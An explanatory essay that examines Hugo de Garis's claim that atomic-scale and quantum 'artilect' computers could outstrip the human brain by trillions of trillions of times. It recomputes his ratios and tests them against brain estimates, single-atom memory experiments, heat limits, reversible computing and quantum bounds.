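# Hugo de Garis's argument that machines could exceed the human brain trillions of trillions of times

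## What de Garis claimed and how the claim grew

Hugo de Garis is an Australian researcher who trained in theoretical physics and later built artificial neural networks. From the late 1980s he argued that twenty-first-century computers could exceed the human brain by so large a factor that they could fairly be called "godlike". He called such a machine an artilect, short for "artificial intellect". The factor changed from one text to another. In 2008 he put it at a trillion trillion for a machine that fits in the hand, and a trillion trillion trillion for one as big as an asteroid.

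De Garis is probably better known for a forecast he drew from his claim about computing capacity, that people who want to build artilects and people who fear them will fight a war that kills billions. Readers can examine the capacity claim without taking a view on the war.

In *The Artilect War* (2001), the draft of a book he published in 2005, de Garis recounts how he took degrees in applied mathematics and theoretical physics, grew bored with computer work in industry, and returned to university at 40 for a doctorate in artificial intelligence. He came to specialise in evolving neural networks, which are sets of simulated brain cells joined by connections of different strengths. To find good strengths, he generated a hundred or so random networks, measured how well each did a task such as making a pair of stick legs walk, copied the best ones with small random changes, and repeated the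 process hundreds of times. In the 1990s he moved to ATR, a Japanese research institute, to do this on a much larger scale. *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains* (de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara) describes hardware that evolved a network of roughly 1,000 neurons in about a second.

### The terms he used

In *Femtotech*, de Garis (2011) defines a bit as a system that can switch between two states. By convention, one state stands for 0 and the other for 1. Each switch is a bit flip, and de Garis came to measure both machines and brains in flips per second. Computational capacity here means how many bits a system can store and how many it can flip per second, regardless of what it does with them, so a machine that flips bits at random can have as much capacity as one that plays chess.

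His numbers are too long to write out, so they appear here as powers of ten. 10^24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros, or a trillion trillion. Multiplying two powers of ten means adding their exponents, and dividing them means subtracting. Differences are easy to underrate in this notation because 10^39 looks much like 10^36 but is a thousand times larger.

Moore's law is Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's 1965 observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two.

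### The argument as a chain

De Garis set out the steps most fully in *The Artilect War*, a paper for a 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence. The paper has the same title as his book.

De Garis starts from Moore's law. If components keep shrinking at the historical pace, he reasons, a single atom will be able to hold one bit by about 2020. In the 2001 draft he suggests that an atom with an electron at a raised energy level would stand for 1, and an atom in its ordinary state for 0. A handheld object, such as an apple, has about 10^24 atoms, so a computer of that size could store about 10^24 bits. He calls this device the Avogadro machine, after the chemist Amedeo Avogadro. He also assumes that an atom could change state in a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds), which gives roughly 10^40 bit flips per second. *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, by the physicist Seth Lloyd, also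 gives this rate for ordinary matter.

De Garis accepted that conventional circuits at this density would get hot enough to explode. He proposed using reversible computing, which never erases information and so, in principle, avoids the heat that erasure produces. Without that heat, he saw no reason to keep circuits small or flat, as they are on today's chips. He thought a computer could be a solid block the size of a room, a city, or an asteroid hundreds of kilometres across, and that gravity might become a problem only at the size of moons and planets.

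De Garis next turned to quantum computing. A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and a register of N qubits can be in a combination of all 2^N possible strings of 0s and 1s. De Garis took this to mean that a quantum computer can do 2^N things at a time where an ordinary computer does one. He set N at 10^40 for an asteroid and then called his own estimates "astronomically TOO SMALL". He also noted that the quantum computers of the day handled about seven qubits.

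De Garis acknowledged that such capacity alone would not make a machine intelligent. In 2008 he wrote that the best supercomputers already processed bits at close to the brain's rate but were still far from human intelligence. He expected neuroscience to supply the missing design. Molecule-sized instruments would show how the brain's circuits work, and engineers would copy the principles into machines. They would evolve any design too complicated to draw up, as he had done with his networks. He concluded that a machine with both that capacity and such a design would be godlike.

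De Garis's figure for the handheld machine comes from shrinking components to atoms and switching them quickly. His figure for the asteroid-sized machine comes from avoiding heat, which removes the limit on the machine's size. Quantum computing takes up considerable space in the 2001 draft but enters none of the ratios he actually calculated, so rejecting the 2^N step would not change them. Doubts about heat matter more because, by de Garis's own account, any atomic-scale machine that erases information in the usual way would destroy itself, including the handheld version.

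### From faster signals to counted atoms

In June 1989, de Garis predicted in *What If AI Succeeds?* that within a human generation computers would have as many artificial neurons as the brain has real ones, and that within two generations researchers would know how to use them in brainlike ways. He was predicting parity in components, and the early versions of his argument did not refer to atoms.

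*The 21st. Century Artilect*, an essay he wrote in May of the same year, goes further and gives several reasons why a machine might surpass the human brain (de Garis, 1990). Signals between neurons travel at hundreds of metres per second, while electronic signals move at close to the speed of light, about a million times faster. The brain has a fixed number of cells in a layout that the genes specify, whereas an artilect has "no obvious limit" on the components it can add. An artilect could also test random changes to parts of its own structure and keep those that worked. Since a smarter machine would presumably be better at redesigning itself, the process might accelerate until humans were to artilects as mice are to humans.

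He saw a difficulty in this last idea: if structures at the top of the machine judge changes to the rest, something else must judge changes to those structures. He tentatively proposed survival, the same test that animals face in evolution. The essay gives no ratio of machine capacity to brain capacity. Its largest multiple related to capacity is a million, which applies only to signal speed.

De Garis was using very large numbers by 1996. *CAM-Brain*, a long technical paper, is almost entirely about his project at ATR, which was then preparing to evolve circuits of some 25,000 artificial neurons. In the closing summary, he remarks that reversible quantum computing would allow three-dimensional circuits that do not melt, and hence asteroid computers of 10^40 components with one bit per atom. He contrasts these with the human brain "with its pitiful trillion neurons". The summary already included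 his points about shrinkage, heat and size, but he did not yet divide the number of components by the number of neurons.

In the 2001 draft, de Garis did the division in a form he later abandoned. He allowed a trillion bits to simulate one neuron, which he thought might be overkill, and took the brain to have about 10^10 neurons. An asteroid of 10^40 bits would then hold the equivalent of 10^18 human brains. Electronic signalling would also make each one run a million times faster than a human brain. At that speed, he estimated, the machine could complete a doctorate that takes a person four years, at eight hours a day, in about 30 seconds. In the same draft, he credited a grain of sugar with trillions of times the brain's potential computing capacity. If a mother added such a grain to her baby's brain, he wrote, the child would spend only about a trillionth of its mental capacity on human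 thoughts.

Elsewhere in the draft, de Garis describes machines "trillions of trillions of trillions" of times smarter than people, a factor of at least 10^36. His worked example gives 10^18 brains at a million times the speed, or 10^24, which is smaller by a factor of at least a trillion. He may have had quantum computing in mind for the difference, since he sometimes mentions it alongside the larger figure, but he does not show how it would produce that figure.

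In February 2001, de Garis switched from counting simulated brains to comparing bit flips per second. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (de Garis, 2001), an article for the website of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, he gives figures of 10^16 for the brain and 10^55 for the asteroid, although the second figure fits an asteroid of 10^40 atoms and he says this one has 10^36. The ratio of 10^39 is the highest he calculated in any of these texts. The 2008 paper keeps the unit and the brain's figure but lowers the asteroid's to 10^52, without giving a reason, and adds the handheld machine at 10^40.

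| Version | Machine | Stated capacity | Stated superiority over the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay written in 1989 | Self-modifying artilect with no fixed size | Signals a million times faster; no count of atoms or bits | No figure; humans as mice |
| CAM-Brain paper, 1996 | Asteroid computer | 10^40 components, one bit per atom | No figure; "vastly superior" |
| Book draft, 2001 | Asteroid computer | 10^40 stored bits | 10^18 brains, each a million times faster; elsewhere "trillions of trillions of trillions" |
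| Kurzweil website article, 2001 | Asteroid computer | 10^55 bit flips per second | 10^39 |
| Conference paper, 2008 | Handheld Avogadro machine | 10^40 bit flips per second | 10^24 |
| Conference paper, 2008 | Asteroid computer | 10^52 bit flips per second | 10^36 |

The number 10^40 is easy to misread when comparing these texts because it refers to different quantities. In 1996 and in the draft, it is the number of bits that an asteroid can store, but in 2008 it is the number of bits that a handheld machine can flip in a second. The 2008 paper is also confusing because the heading over the calculation gives capacities 10^24 times the human level, while the text beneath it gives 10^36. Both figures are right on de Garis's assumptions, since the first fits the handheld machine and the second fits the asteroid.

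His estimate of the number of neurons in the brain also changed, from a trillion in the essay and the CAM-Brain paper to tens of billions in the draft and 100 billion in 2008. These changes mattered little compared with the changes in his estimates for the machine. Those estimates rose most when he began to count atoms, some time between 1989 and 1996, and his figure for the asteroid fell after early 2001.

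### Femtotech

De Garis went beyond one bit per atom. His 2001 draft already mentions "femtotech", meaning engineering at the scale of a femtometre (10^-15 metres), roughly the size of a proton, and ten years later he devoted an essay to it. He skips the scale in between, picotechnology, because he argues that nature offers nothing there to build with. An atom is about 10^-10 metres across, and the next thing down is the nucleus, about 100,000 times smaller. The nucleus consists of protons and neutrons, which are made of quarks held together by particles called gluons. He planned to search the physics of quarks and gluons for behaviour that could serve as a bit and as three logic gates, NOT, OR and AND. Any logical circuit can be built from those three gates, so finding a match for each would be enough, in principle, for a computer. He reports that he found candidates quickly.

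De Garis calculated how far femtotech could outperform nanotechnology in an article for Humanity Plus Magazine, which the Lifeboat Foundation quotes on its website. A femtometre is a millionth of a nanometre. If components shrink a million-fold in each of three dimensions, a given volume holds 10^18 times as many of them. They are also a million times closer together, so signals travelling at the speed of light arrive 10^6 times sooner. Multiplying the two gives a total gain of 10^24. Paul Gilster repeated the estimate in 2014 on his site Centauri Dreams, in an article about de Garis's suggestion that very old civilisations may have shrunk themselves to the size of a proton or smaller.

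This 10^24 should not be multiplied by the 10^24 for the Avogadro machine, because the femtotech calculation starts from components a nanometre across, while the Avogadro machine already uses single atoms, which are ten times smaller. Going from atom to nucleus shrinks components by a factor of 10^5, which on the same reasoning increases density by 10^15 and speed by 10^5, for a total gain of 10^20. The density gain is per unit of volume, not per unit of matter. A carbon atom has 12 protons and neutrons, and so 36 quarks, however tightly they are packed. Most of the 10^15 comes from removing the empty space inside atoms, so a block of matter in that state would be about 10^15 times heavier than an ordinary block of the same size.

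The essay offers a way to match logic gates to particle behaviour, not a device. One reader of Centauri Dreams also objected in the comments that nuclear interactions, though fast, involve far more energy than the ones computers use now, so a femtotech computer would consume a huge amount of power and give off a lot of waste heat. The reader suggested that the surface of a neutron star might suit it.

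## How to calculate the ratio of machine to brain

The capacity ratio is the number of bit flips a machine makes per second divided by the number a human brain makes. In 2008 de Garis found both numbers by multiplying a few round figures, so the calculation is easy to redo.

### The 2008 sum

The handheld machine's 10^24 atoms, each flipping 10^15 times a second, make 10^39 flips per second, although de Garis writes "roughly" 10^40. The extra factor of ten may not be a mistake, since 10^24 carbon atoms weigh only about 20 grams. A 200-gram apple, which is mostly water, has about 2 x 10^25 atoms and would reach 2 x 10^40 flips per second at the same rate.

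De Garis assumes that the brain has 10^11 neurons, each with 10^4 synapses (connections to other neurons), and that each synapse signals at up to 10 bits a second. Multiplying these numbers gives 10^16 bits a second for the whole brain. Dividing his machine figure of 10^40 by 10^16 gives a ratio of 10^24, and dividing his asteroid figure of 10^52 by 10^16 gives 10^36.

De Garis's asteroid figures are less consistent. In his article for Kurzweil's website, he used the flip rate of 10^40 atoms for an asteroid of 10^36 atoms, which made his ratio of 10^39 ten thousand times too high. His 2008 figure of 10^52 would require 10^37 atoms. He may have got it by scaling up the handheld machine's figure of 10^40. The asteroid's 10^36 atoms are 10^12 times as many as the handheld machine's 10^24, and 10^12 times 10^40 is 10^52.

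None of these counts fits an object hundreds of kilometres across. An average atom in rock weighs about 3.5 x 10^-26 kilograms, and a cubic metre of rock weighs about 3,000 kilograms. At that density, 10^40 atoms make a ball about 6 kilometres wide, and 10^36 atoms make one less than 300 metres wide. An asteroid 200 kilometres wide has about 4 x 10^44 atoms. De Garis's error therefore understates his case, since on his own assumptions an asteroid of that size would outperform the brain by a factor of more than 10^43.

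There is a more serious discrepancy when the method of de Garis's 2001 draft is applied to the handheld machine. The draft allowed 10^12 bits per neuron, so a simulated brain of 10^10 neurons would need 10^22 bits, and a handheld machine of 10^24 bits could hold only a hundred simulated brains. If each ran a million times faster than a real brain, the machine would be equivalent to 10^8 brains, not 10^24. The grain of sugar that de Garis credited with trillions of times the brain's capacity has fewer than 10^20 atoms and could not hold even one simulated brain.

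The two methods give different ratios because they make different assumptions about how much computing it takes to match a neuron. When de Garis counts flips, he treats one flip of one atom as equivalent to one bit of signal at a synapse. When he counts simulated brains, he assumes that a computer needs a great many bits to reproduce what a neuron does. Even at a million bits per neuron, the handheld machine could simulate only 10^14 brains.

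### Is 10^16 a good figure for the brain?

The estimate for the brain was ordinary for its time. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) reported published estimates from 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second. In an interview, *How Fast, How Small, and How Powerful?* (2001), Seth Lloyd put his own brain at about 10^15 bits per second, though he said he didn't know what it all meant.

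In the most thorough survey, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods of estimation. One method estimates how much arithmetic a computer would need to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to do the brain's tasks. Another scales up from a part of the brain, such as the retina, whose job artificial systems can already approximate. He found 10^13 to 10^17 floating-point operations per second plausible, thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at less than 10%.

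A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in scientific notation. A chip flips many bits to do it, so Carlsmith's figures do not convert directly into de Garis's unit. Carlsmith also asked how much computing would be enough to match the brain, rather than how much the brain does. He warned against reading his figure as the brain's unique "equivalent".

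Newer estimates still differ. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses Carlsmith's 10^15. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives 10^15 to 10^17, depending on which neural events count as operations. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives about 6 x 10^18. If the difference in units is ignored, replacing 10^16 with the last figure would cut de Garis's ratio by a factor of about 600, and even Carlsmith's unlikely 10^21 would leave a ratio of 10^19.

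Physics also limits how many bits a brain could rewrite each second, because erasing a bit releases a minimum amount of heat and a brain runs on about 20 watts. *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026) derives a limit of 6.7 x 10^21 bits per second. A machine making 10^40 flips per second would still be ahead by a factor of more than 10^18. So if such a machine is possible, it would exceed the brain under any reasonable estimate of the brain's signalling.

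Human behaviour gives a very different number. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) calculated how much information people's actions carry. A skilled typist makes about ten keystrokes a second, and each letter carries only about one bit because English is so predictable, so typing conveys about 10 bits per second. A Rubik's cube has about 2^65 arrangements, and a record-holder in blindfolded solving memorised one in 5.5 seconds, which is about 12 bits per second. Most of the tasks they reviewed came out between 5 and 50 bits per second.

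Dividing 10^40 by 10 would compare everything happening inside the machine with only the person's output, raising the ratio to 10^39. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the 10 bits measure how fast someone settles which of a task's possible outcomes will happen. When typing, hitting a key slightly harder adds nothing, because the text stays the same. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times (2024) that including unconscious signals would give a vastly higher rate.

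The finding is useful here mainly because it shows how much two valid measurements of the same person can differ. If de Garis's figure of 10^16 is right, the brain makes about 10^15 internal signals for every bit that shows up in behaviour. Nobody knows the corresponding number for an artilect, and de Garis did not estimate one.

### What counts as a flip

de Garis counts every atom in the machine. In the brain he counts only signals at synapses, and leaves out the atoms that make up the synapses, the rest of the cell and the water around it. The two halves of his ratio therefore measure different things.

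Zheng and Meister estimate that a typical neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits per second. De Garis assigns that rate to each of the neuron's 10^4 synapses, although they all receive the same train of pulses. Counting each neuron's signal once gives 10^12 bits per second for the brain. Counting every synapse is also defensible, since each passes the signal on with its own strength.

Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, show that the estimate of the brain's operations per second rises as the unit counted gets smaller. Counting the information in the brain's pulse trains gives a few times 10^12 operations per second, and counting the firing of neurons or synapses gives 10^15 to 10^18. Counting single molecules of neurotransmitter, the chemical that carries the signal across a synapse, gives 10^19, because 10^11 neurons fire about ten times a second, each has about 10^3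 synapses, and each synapse releases about 10^4 molecules each time. By the same chemical measure, the whole body performs 10^20 to 10^22 operations per second, so brain signalling accounts for at most a few percent of them.

One can also count the brain's activity at the level of atoms, which is where de Garis starts with the machine. The rough calculation here comes from neither de Garis nor his critics. A brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and is mostly water, so it has about 10^26 atoms. At body temperature, each atom vibrates about 10^13 times a second. (*Does a label survive the loop?* puts the fastest change that thermal energy allows at 3.9 x 10^-14 seconds, which is close to this rate.) That makes 10^39 changes per second, the same as 10^24 atoms flipping every femtosecond.

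By this measure the handheld machine has no advantage, partly because the brain is heavier. A machine with as many atoms as a brain would make 10^41 flips per second, 100 times the brain's total vibrations, because each atom would flip 10^15 times per second rather than vibrate 10^13 times. Nearly all of the 10^24 ratio comes from counting atoms in the machine but synaptic signals in the brain.

| What one counts in the brain | Rate per second | Ratio for a machine making 10^40 flips |
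|---|---|---|
| Information in behaviour (Zheng and Meister) | 10 | 10^39 |
| Information in pulse trains (Lloyd and Reilly) | a few times 10^12 | more than 10^27 |
| Signals at synapses (de Garis) | 10^16 | 10^24 |
| Neurotransmitter molecules (Lloyd and Reilly) | 10^19 | 10^21 |
| Most bits that 20 watts could rewrite (*Does a label survive the loop?*) | 6.7 x 10^21 | about 10^18 |
| Vibrations of atoms (rough calculation above) | 10^39 | 10 |

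De Garis has a good reply. The brain does not use the vibrations of its atoms to compute, whereas engineers would build the Avogadro machine so that each atom held a bit that a program could read and change. This is surely the difference that matters, because a brick's atoms also vibrate and nobody thinks a brick rivals the brain.

Lloyd made a similar point about the brain in 2001. Many atomic nuclei have a property called spin, which can store a bit, and he guessed that the spins in a brain could hold about 10^28 bits. That seems too high, since it is about a hundred times the number of atoms in a brain. But he said that, as far as anyone knew, the brain did not use these spins, and he called the idea of a second computation running on them "fantasy".

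But if only usable flips count in the brain, the same rule should apply to the machine, where de Garis assumes that every flip is usable. He sets aside no atoms for wiring, control, error correction or structural support. Lloyd pointed out that laptops of the day stored about 10^10 bits and spread each bit over many particles, partly to keep it stable and controllable. A one-kilogram laptop has something like 10^25 atoms, so it had about 10^15 atoms for every bit. Memory has become much denser since, but the example shows that a computer can have far more atoms than bits.

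A fair ratio would account for how many of the machine's bit flips it takes to do the work of one synaptic signal. If it took a million, the ratio would fall from 10^24 to 10^18, and if it took a trillion, to 10^12. The machine's lead would still be huge in both cases, but de Garis gives no reason to choose any of these three ratios over the others.

### Two to the power of 10^40

Quantum computing would far exceed all of these numbers if it worked as de Garis described in 2001. Each extra qubit doubles the number of strings that a register can combine. De Garis treated every atom of his asteroid as a qubit and reached 2 to the power of 10^40, a number about 3 x 10^39 digits long. He wrote that a quantum computer can do in one test what often takes an ordinary computer a separate test for each string.

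De Garis was right that one operation can act on the whole combination of strings. But measuring the register gives only one string, at random, with odds that depend on the combination, and the rest is lost. The mathematician Alexander Holevo proved in 1973 that measuring N qubits yields at most N bits of information. An asteroid of 10^40 qubits could therefore deliver at most 10^40 bits per reading, the same number its atoms would hold as ordinary bits.

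A quantum algorithm has to make the wrong answers cancel out before anyone measures the result. How well it can do so depends on the problem. Suppose one of 2^80 items (about 10^24) is the right one, and the only way to find it is to test items. An ordinary computer would need about 6 x 10^23 tests on average, while a quantum computer, by de Garis's account, would need one.

Lov Grover's quantum search algorithm, published in 1996, needs about 9 x 10^11 steps. It starts with all the items equally likely, and each step makes the right one a little more likely. The number of steps grows with the square root of the number of items. In 1997, four years before de Garis wrote his draft, Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani published a proof that no quantum algorithm can do fundamentally better on this kind of search. A gain of nearly a trillion is useful, but it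 is far smaller than 10^24.

Some problems have a structure that allows much larger gains. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm factors a large number by finding a repeating pattern, and the wrong answers cancel almost completely. Its advantage over the best known ordinary methods grows roughly exponentially with the length of the number. Simulating molecules and other quantum systems may also allow large gains. A quantum artilect might be enormously better at some tasks and only modestly better, or no better, at others, so no single multiplier describes it.

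A recent dispute shows how badly 2^N can mislead. In July 2026 IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced that they had encoded 70 logical qubits (qubits protected against errors) and run a calculation in 15 minutes that was beyond the leading classical methods. *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (Qiu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers soon reproduced the result on ordinary computers. Qiu and colleagues themselves worked on two related runs, using eight graphics processors.

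One of the two used 70 qubits and so had 2^70 possible strings, about 10^21. Qiu and colleagues noticed that half of the output bits were in effect fair coin flips, which any computer can generate. They could work out the other half from a list of 2^35 numbers, about 34 billion, which fits in the memory of two of the processors. They finished in 1,265 seconds, against 1,950 for the quantum machine, and their results were more accurate. So the calculation did not need 2^70 steps, even though the quantum computer handled 2^70 strings at once. The shortcut depends on the structure of that calculation, and they expect it to become impractical between 80 and 90 qubits.

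De Garis also argued that an artilect would have to be a quantum computer because its parts would be the size of atoms. But quantum mechanics governs all atoms, including those in a grain of salt, so having atom-sized parts does not make a machine a quantum computer. A quantum computer needs precise control over how its qubits interact, and the qubits must stay isolated from their surroundings because stray contact destroys the combination of 0 and 1. In De Garis's design for one bit per atom, each atom is in one energy level or the other, so it stores an ordinary bit.

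### From seven qubits to error correction

In 2001, when quantum computers had about seven qubits, de Garis was counting on error correction, which was then mostly theory, and he has turned out to be right. Error correction spreads one logical qubit over many physical ones, so that a few can fail without spoiling the calculation. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, used 73 physical qubits to protect one logical qubit on a machine built by Quantinuum. They saw three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 correction cycles each, or about five errors per million cycles.

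Storing a qubit is easier than computing with it. On the same 98-qubit machine, *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) reports about three errors per 10,000 operations on a pair of logical qubits. According to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026), Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase have run algorithms on up to 12 logical qubits made from 97 physical ones, but without showing that the whole calculation was protected against faults. *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026) describes a less demanding approach, in which the IBM and Chicago team used 76 physical qubits to detect errors and discarded the runs in which a check failed. Qiu and colleagues write that machines that could factor large numbers "do not yet exist".

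Twelve logical qubits are far fewer than 10^40, but the overhead of error correction would not by itself rule out a gigantic register. In Lavasani and colleagues' experiment, each step up in code size cut the error rate about twelvefold. If that held for some 30 further steps, which is a very large extrapolation, about 7,000 atoms per logical qubit would keep an asteroid of 10^40 atoms below one expected error per cycle. The asteroid would then have around 10^36 logical qubits, and Holevo's limit would apply to each of them.

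## How to check whether such a machine could be built

De Garis's handheld machine would have to store a bit in every atom and flip each bit every femtosecond without destroying itself. A larger machine would also have to send signals across itself fast enough to think as a whole. Published measurements and some arithmetic are enough to check whether these requirements can be met.

### One bit per atom

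De Garis expected Moore's law to reach one bit per atom by about 2020, which was early even by the forecasts of the time. In *Physical Limits of Computing* (about 2002), Michael Frank extended the chip industry's 1999 roadmap and found that wires would approach the width of an atom between about 2040 and 2050, if the trend lasted that long.

Physicists had by then stored bits in single atoms. In *Atomic Scale Memory at a Silicon Surface* (2002), Bennewitz, Crain and colleagues used the presence of a silicon atom to represent 1 and its absence to represent 0. They wrote a 0 by lifting the atom off with a scanning tunnelling microscope, whose needle is sharp enough to sense single atoms. Each bit took up the area of 20 surface atoms, according to the survey *Probe-based data storage* (2015), and could be written only once.

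Kalff, Rebergen and colleagues (2016), in *A kilobyte rewritable atomic memory*, made a rewritable version. They covered copper with a square grid of chlorine atoms, leaving gaps at some sites. A chlorine atom above a gap meant 1, and a gap above a chlorine atom meant 0. Each bit needed six sites, because the microscope's automatic control could not lock onto gaps side by side. The memory held 8,128 bits. It ran at 1.5 kelvin (1.5 degrees above absolute zero), but the gaps also stayed in place for at least 44 hours at 77.5 kelvin, about the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

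Reading a block of 64 bits took about a minute and rewriting it took two. Kalff and colleagues thought that faster electronics could read a million bits a second, but at that rate one microscope would still need about 30 billion years to read a memory of 10^24 bits. They also suggested stacking layers 5 nanometres apart. Each bit would then occupy about 6 cubic nanometres, the volume of several hundred atoms in a solid.

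Magnetic atoms come closer to de Garis's picture, since the atom's own state holds the bit. Natterer, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Reading and Writing Single-Atom Magnets*, placed atoms of the metal holmium on a thin film of magnesium oxide. Each atom's magnetism could point up or down, and it kept its direction for hours at 1.2 kelvin. To write a bit, they sent pulses of current through the atom until it flipped. About one electron in a billion caused a flip. They built a two-bit memory. Natterer, Donati and colleagues (2017), in *Thermal and magnetic field stability of holmium single atom magnets*, found that the bits still lasted for many minutes at 35 kelvin.

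More recently, Adachi, Ueda and colleagues (2025), in *Force-Based Reading and Writing of Individual Single-Atom Magnets*, flipped holmium atoms by moving the needle closer, which took almost no current and so produced very little heat. They worked at 4.5 kelvin in a strong magnetic field and held the needle in place for ten seconds while they waited for the flip, whereas de Garis assumed a femtosecond. In all these experiments, the atom that stores the bit sits on a surface of many other atoms, under a microscope enormously larger than the memory.

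De Garis suggested using an excited atom for 1 and an unexcited one for 0. This would make poor memory, because excited atoms usually return to a lower energy state within a fraction of a microsecond. Frank reviewed more stable options, such as nuclear spin or the choice of isotope. He thought that storing up to about ten bits in the space of a hydrogen atom might be possible within a century, so one bit per atom was well within what he believed physics would allow.

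Commercial memory is much further from that density. Kioxia's *Development of a 10th Generation 2Tb 4b/cell BiCS FLASH™ product* (2026) describes a flash memory chip with 37.6 billion bits per square millimetre in 332 layers. In *NAND flash, industry's primary storage technology*, the research institute imec expects a stack of 1,000 layers to be about 30 micrometres thick, or 30 nanometres per layer. If Kioxia's layers are about equally thick, each bit occupies about 270,000 cubic nanometres, or roughly 15 million atoms, not counting the silicon underneath.

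Going from 15 million atoms per bit to one atom per bit takes about 24 doublings of density. At Moore's pace of one doubling every year or two, that would take until between 2050 and the mid-2070s.

The number of atoms used per bit is falling more slowly than the growth in bits per chip suggests. Kioxia (2026) advertises up to 60% more bits per square millimetre than its chips of two generations earlier, and imec projects 100 billion bits per square millimetre by 2030, nearly three times the present figure. But adding layers puts more bits on a chip without using fewer atoms for each one. On imec's figures, a bit would still occupy about 300,000 cubic nanometres in 2030. Manufacturers want thinner layers, which would reduce that volume, and imec's *The success story of NAND Flash memory* describes a new cell design for when the present one stops improving. Neither change comes close to reducing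 the volume by a factor of 15 million.

### Why erasing a bit makes heat

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out that erasing a bit releases at least about 2.9 x 10^-21 joules of heat at room temperature, however well one builds the device. He reasoned that the basic laws of physics never merge two different states into one, so one could in principle work out a system's past from its exact present state. Erasing a bit seems to break this rule, since the memory ends up at 0 whether it held a 0 or a 1 before. The difference between those two states must therefore pass into the random motion of the surrounding atoms, which is heat.

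Ordinary circuits lose information all the time. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. If it outputs 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, and the output doesn't show which. When all four input combinations are equally likely, the gate loses about 1.2 bits on average.

If each of the handheld machine's 10^40 flips a second erased a bit, the machine would release about 3 x 10^19 watts, over 100 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. De Garis was right that it would explode. Frank calculated that a computer running at room temperature on 100 watts can erase at most 3.5 x 10^22 bits a second. That is 3.5 million times de Garis's figure for the human brain's flips per second, instead of 10^24 times.

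To avoid this limit, a computer needs gates that lose no information. De Garis's example is the Fredkin gate, which has three inputs and three outputs. One input, the control, passes through unchanged. If the control is 1, the other two bits swap places, and if it is 0, they stay in place. A second identical gate would restore the original inputs.

A Fredkin gate can also act as an AND gate. If A is on the control line, B on the second line and a constant 0 on the third, the third output is 1 only if A and B are both 1. The other two outputs preserve the rest of the information.

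These extra outputs pile up, and erasing them would produce the heat the gate was meant to avoid. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, found a way around this in 1973. The computer runs the calculation, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the calculation backwards, which turns the leftovers back into the original inputs. De Garis describes this method in his 2001 draft and estimates that it may take twice as long as ordinary computing.

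De Garis does not mention that reversible computing also takes up memory. The leftover bits must be stored until the computation is run backwards. If all 10^24 atoms flip every femtosecond and each flip leaves a bit behind, the machine is full after one femtosecond. Bennett later showed that running backwards in stages saves memory but requires repeating some of the work. Because of such overheads, Frank wrote, reversible computing is "probably not quite as good as it sounds".

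### Is reversible computing "heatless"?

De Garis calls reversible computing "heatless", but Bennett's method avoids only the heat from erasure. Circuits also lose energy to electrical resistance and leakage. Existing reversible circuits reduce resistive losses by moving electric charge gradually. Taking twice as long over a step roughly halves these losses, but de Garis wants each step to take a femtosecond, about a million times faster than today's processors.

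Speed also requires energy. Under the Margolus-Levitin bound, a result from quantum mechanics, a system with energy E can pass through at most 4E/h distinct states per second, where h is Planck's constant. An atom that flips 10^15 times a second therefore needs at least about one electronvolt, or 1.7 x 10^-19 joules. A machine of 10^24 such atoms would need at least about 170 kilojoules in total, less than the food energy in an apple.

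The machine can avoid turning this energy into heat only by reusing it a thousand trillion times a second. At 10^39 flips a second, the flips involve about 1.7 x 10^20 joules per second. To release only 100 watts, the machine must recover all but about one part in 10^18 of that energy. If it lost one percent at each flip, it would take less than a picosecond (10^-12 seconds) to absorb enough heat to vaporise.

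Anders Sandberg, who studied the limits of very large computers, had suggested that reversible logic could deal with the heat problem. In a June 1998 post in a mailing list thread called *Re: MEDIA: Forbes Magazine discusses AI and the Singularity*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (1998) wrote that he thought this unlikely. The reversible designs he knew of made more errors than ordinary ones, and correcting an error means removing disorder from the computer, which releases heat. He added that he might be wrong, and asked whether anyone knew of a reversible design with a low error rate.

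His objection can be quantified for a machine running on 100 watts, which can erase only about one bit for every 3 x 10^16 flips. At room temperature, thermal motion would push a bit over a barrier of one electronvolt about once in 6 x 10^16 tries. Correcting these errors would use up half of the available erasures, before counting any other kind of error.

Frank was more hopeful. He and his colleagues at MIT designed four experimental reversible chips between 1996 and 1999, and he argued that no sceptic had shown that efficient reversible computing was impossible. He cited the physicist Wojciech Zurek, who found that small timing errors would make one kind of reversible computer behave chaotically under classical physics, but that a quantum version could correct its errors while giving off fairly little heat.

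But Frank also noted that nobody had designed a clock that could keep a large reversible machine in step without itself wasting too much energy. The computer scientist Norman Margolus had a design that needed no central clock, but his proof that it ran at a steady rate covered only parts working in parallel along one dimension, and de Garis's solid blocks need three. Frank concluded that it was still an open question whether large reversible machines could compute with arbitrarily little energy.

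In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing demonstrated a test chip that recovers part of the energy its circuits use. This is progress for ordinary electronics, where saving half the power would be valuable. But even a chip that recovered 99% of its energy would lose more than 10^16 times too much for de Garis's machine.

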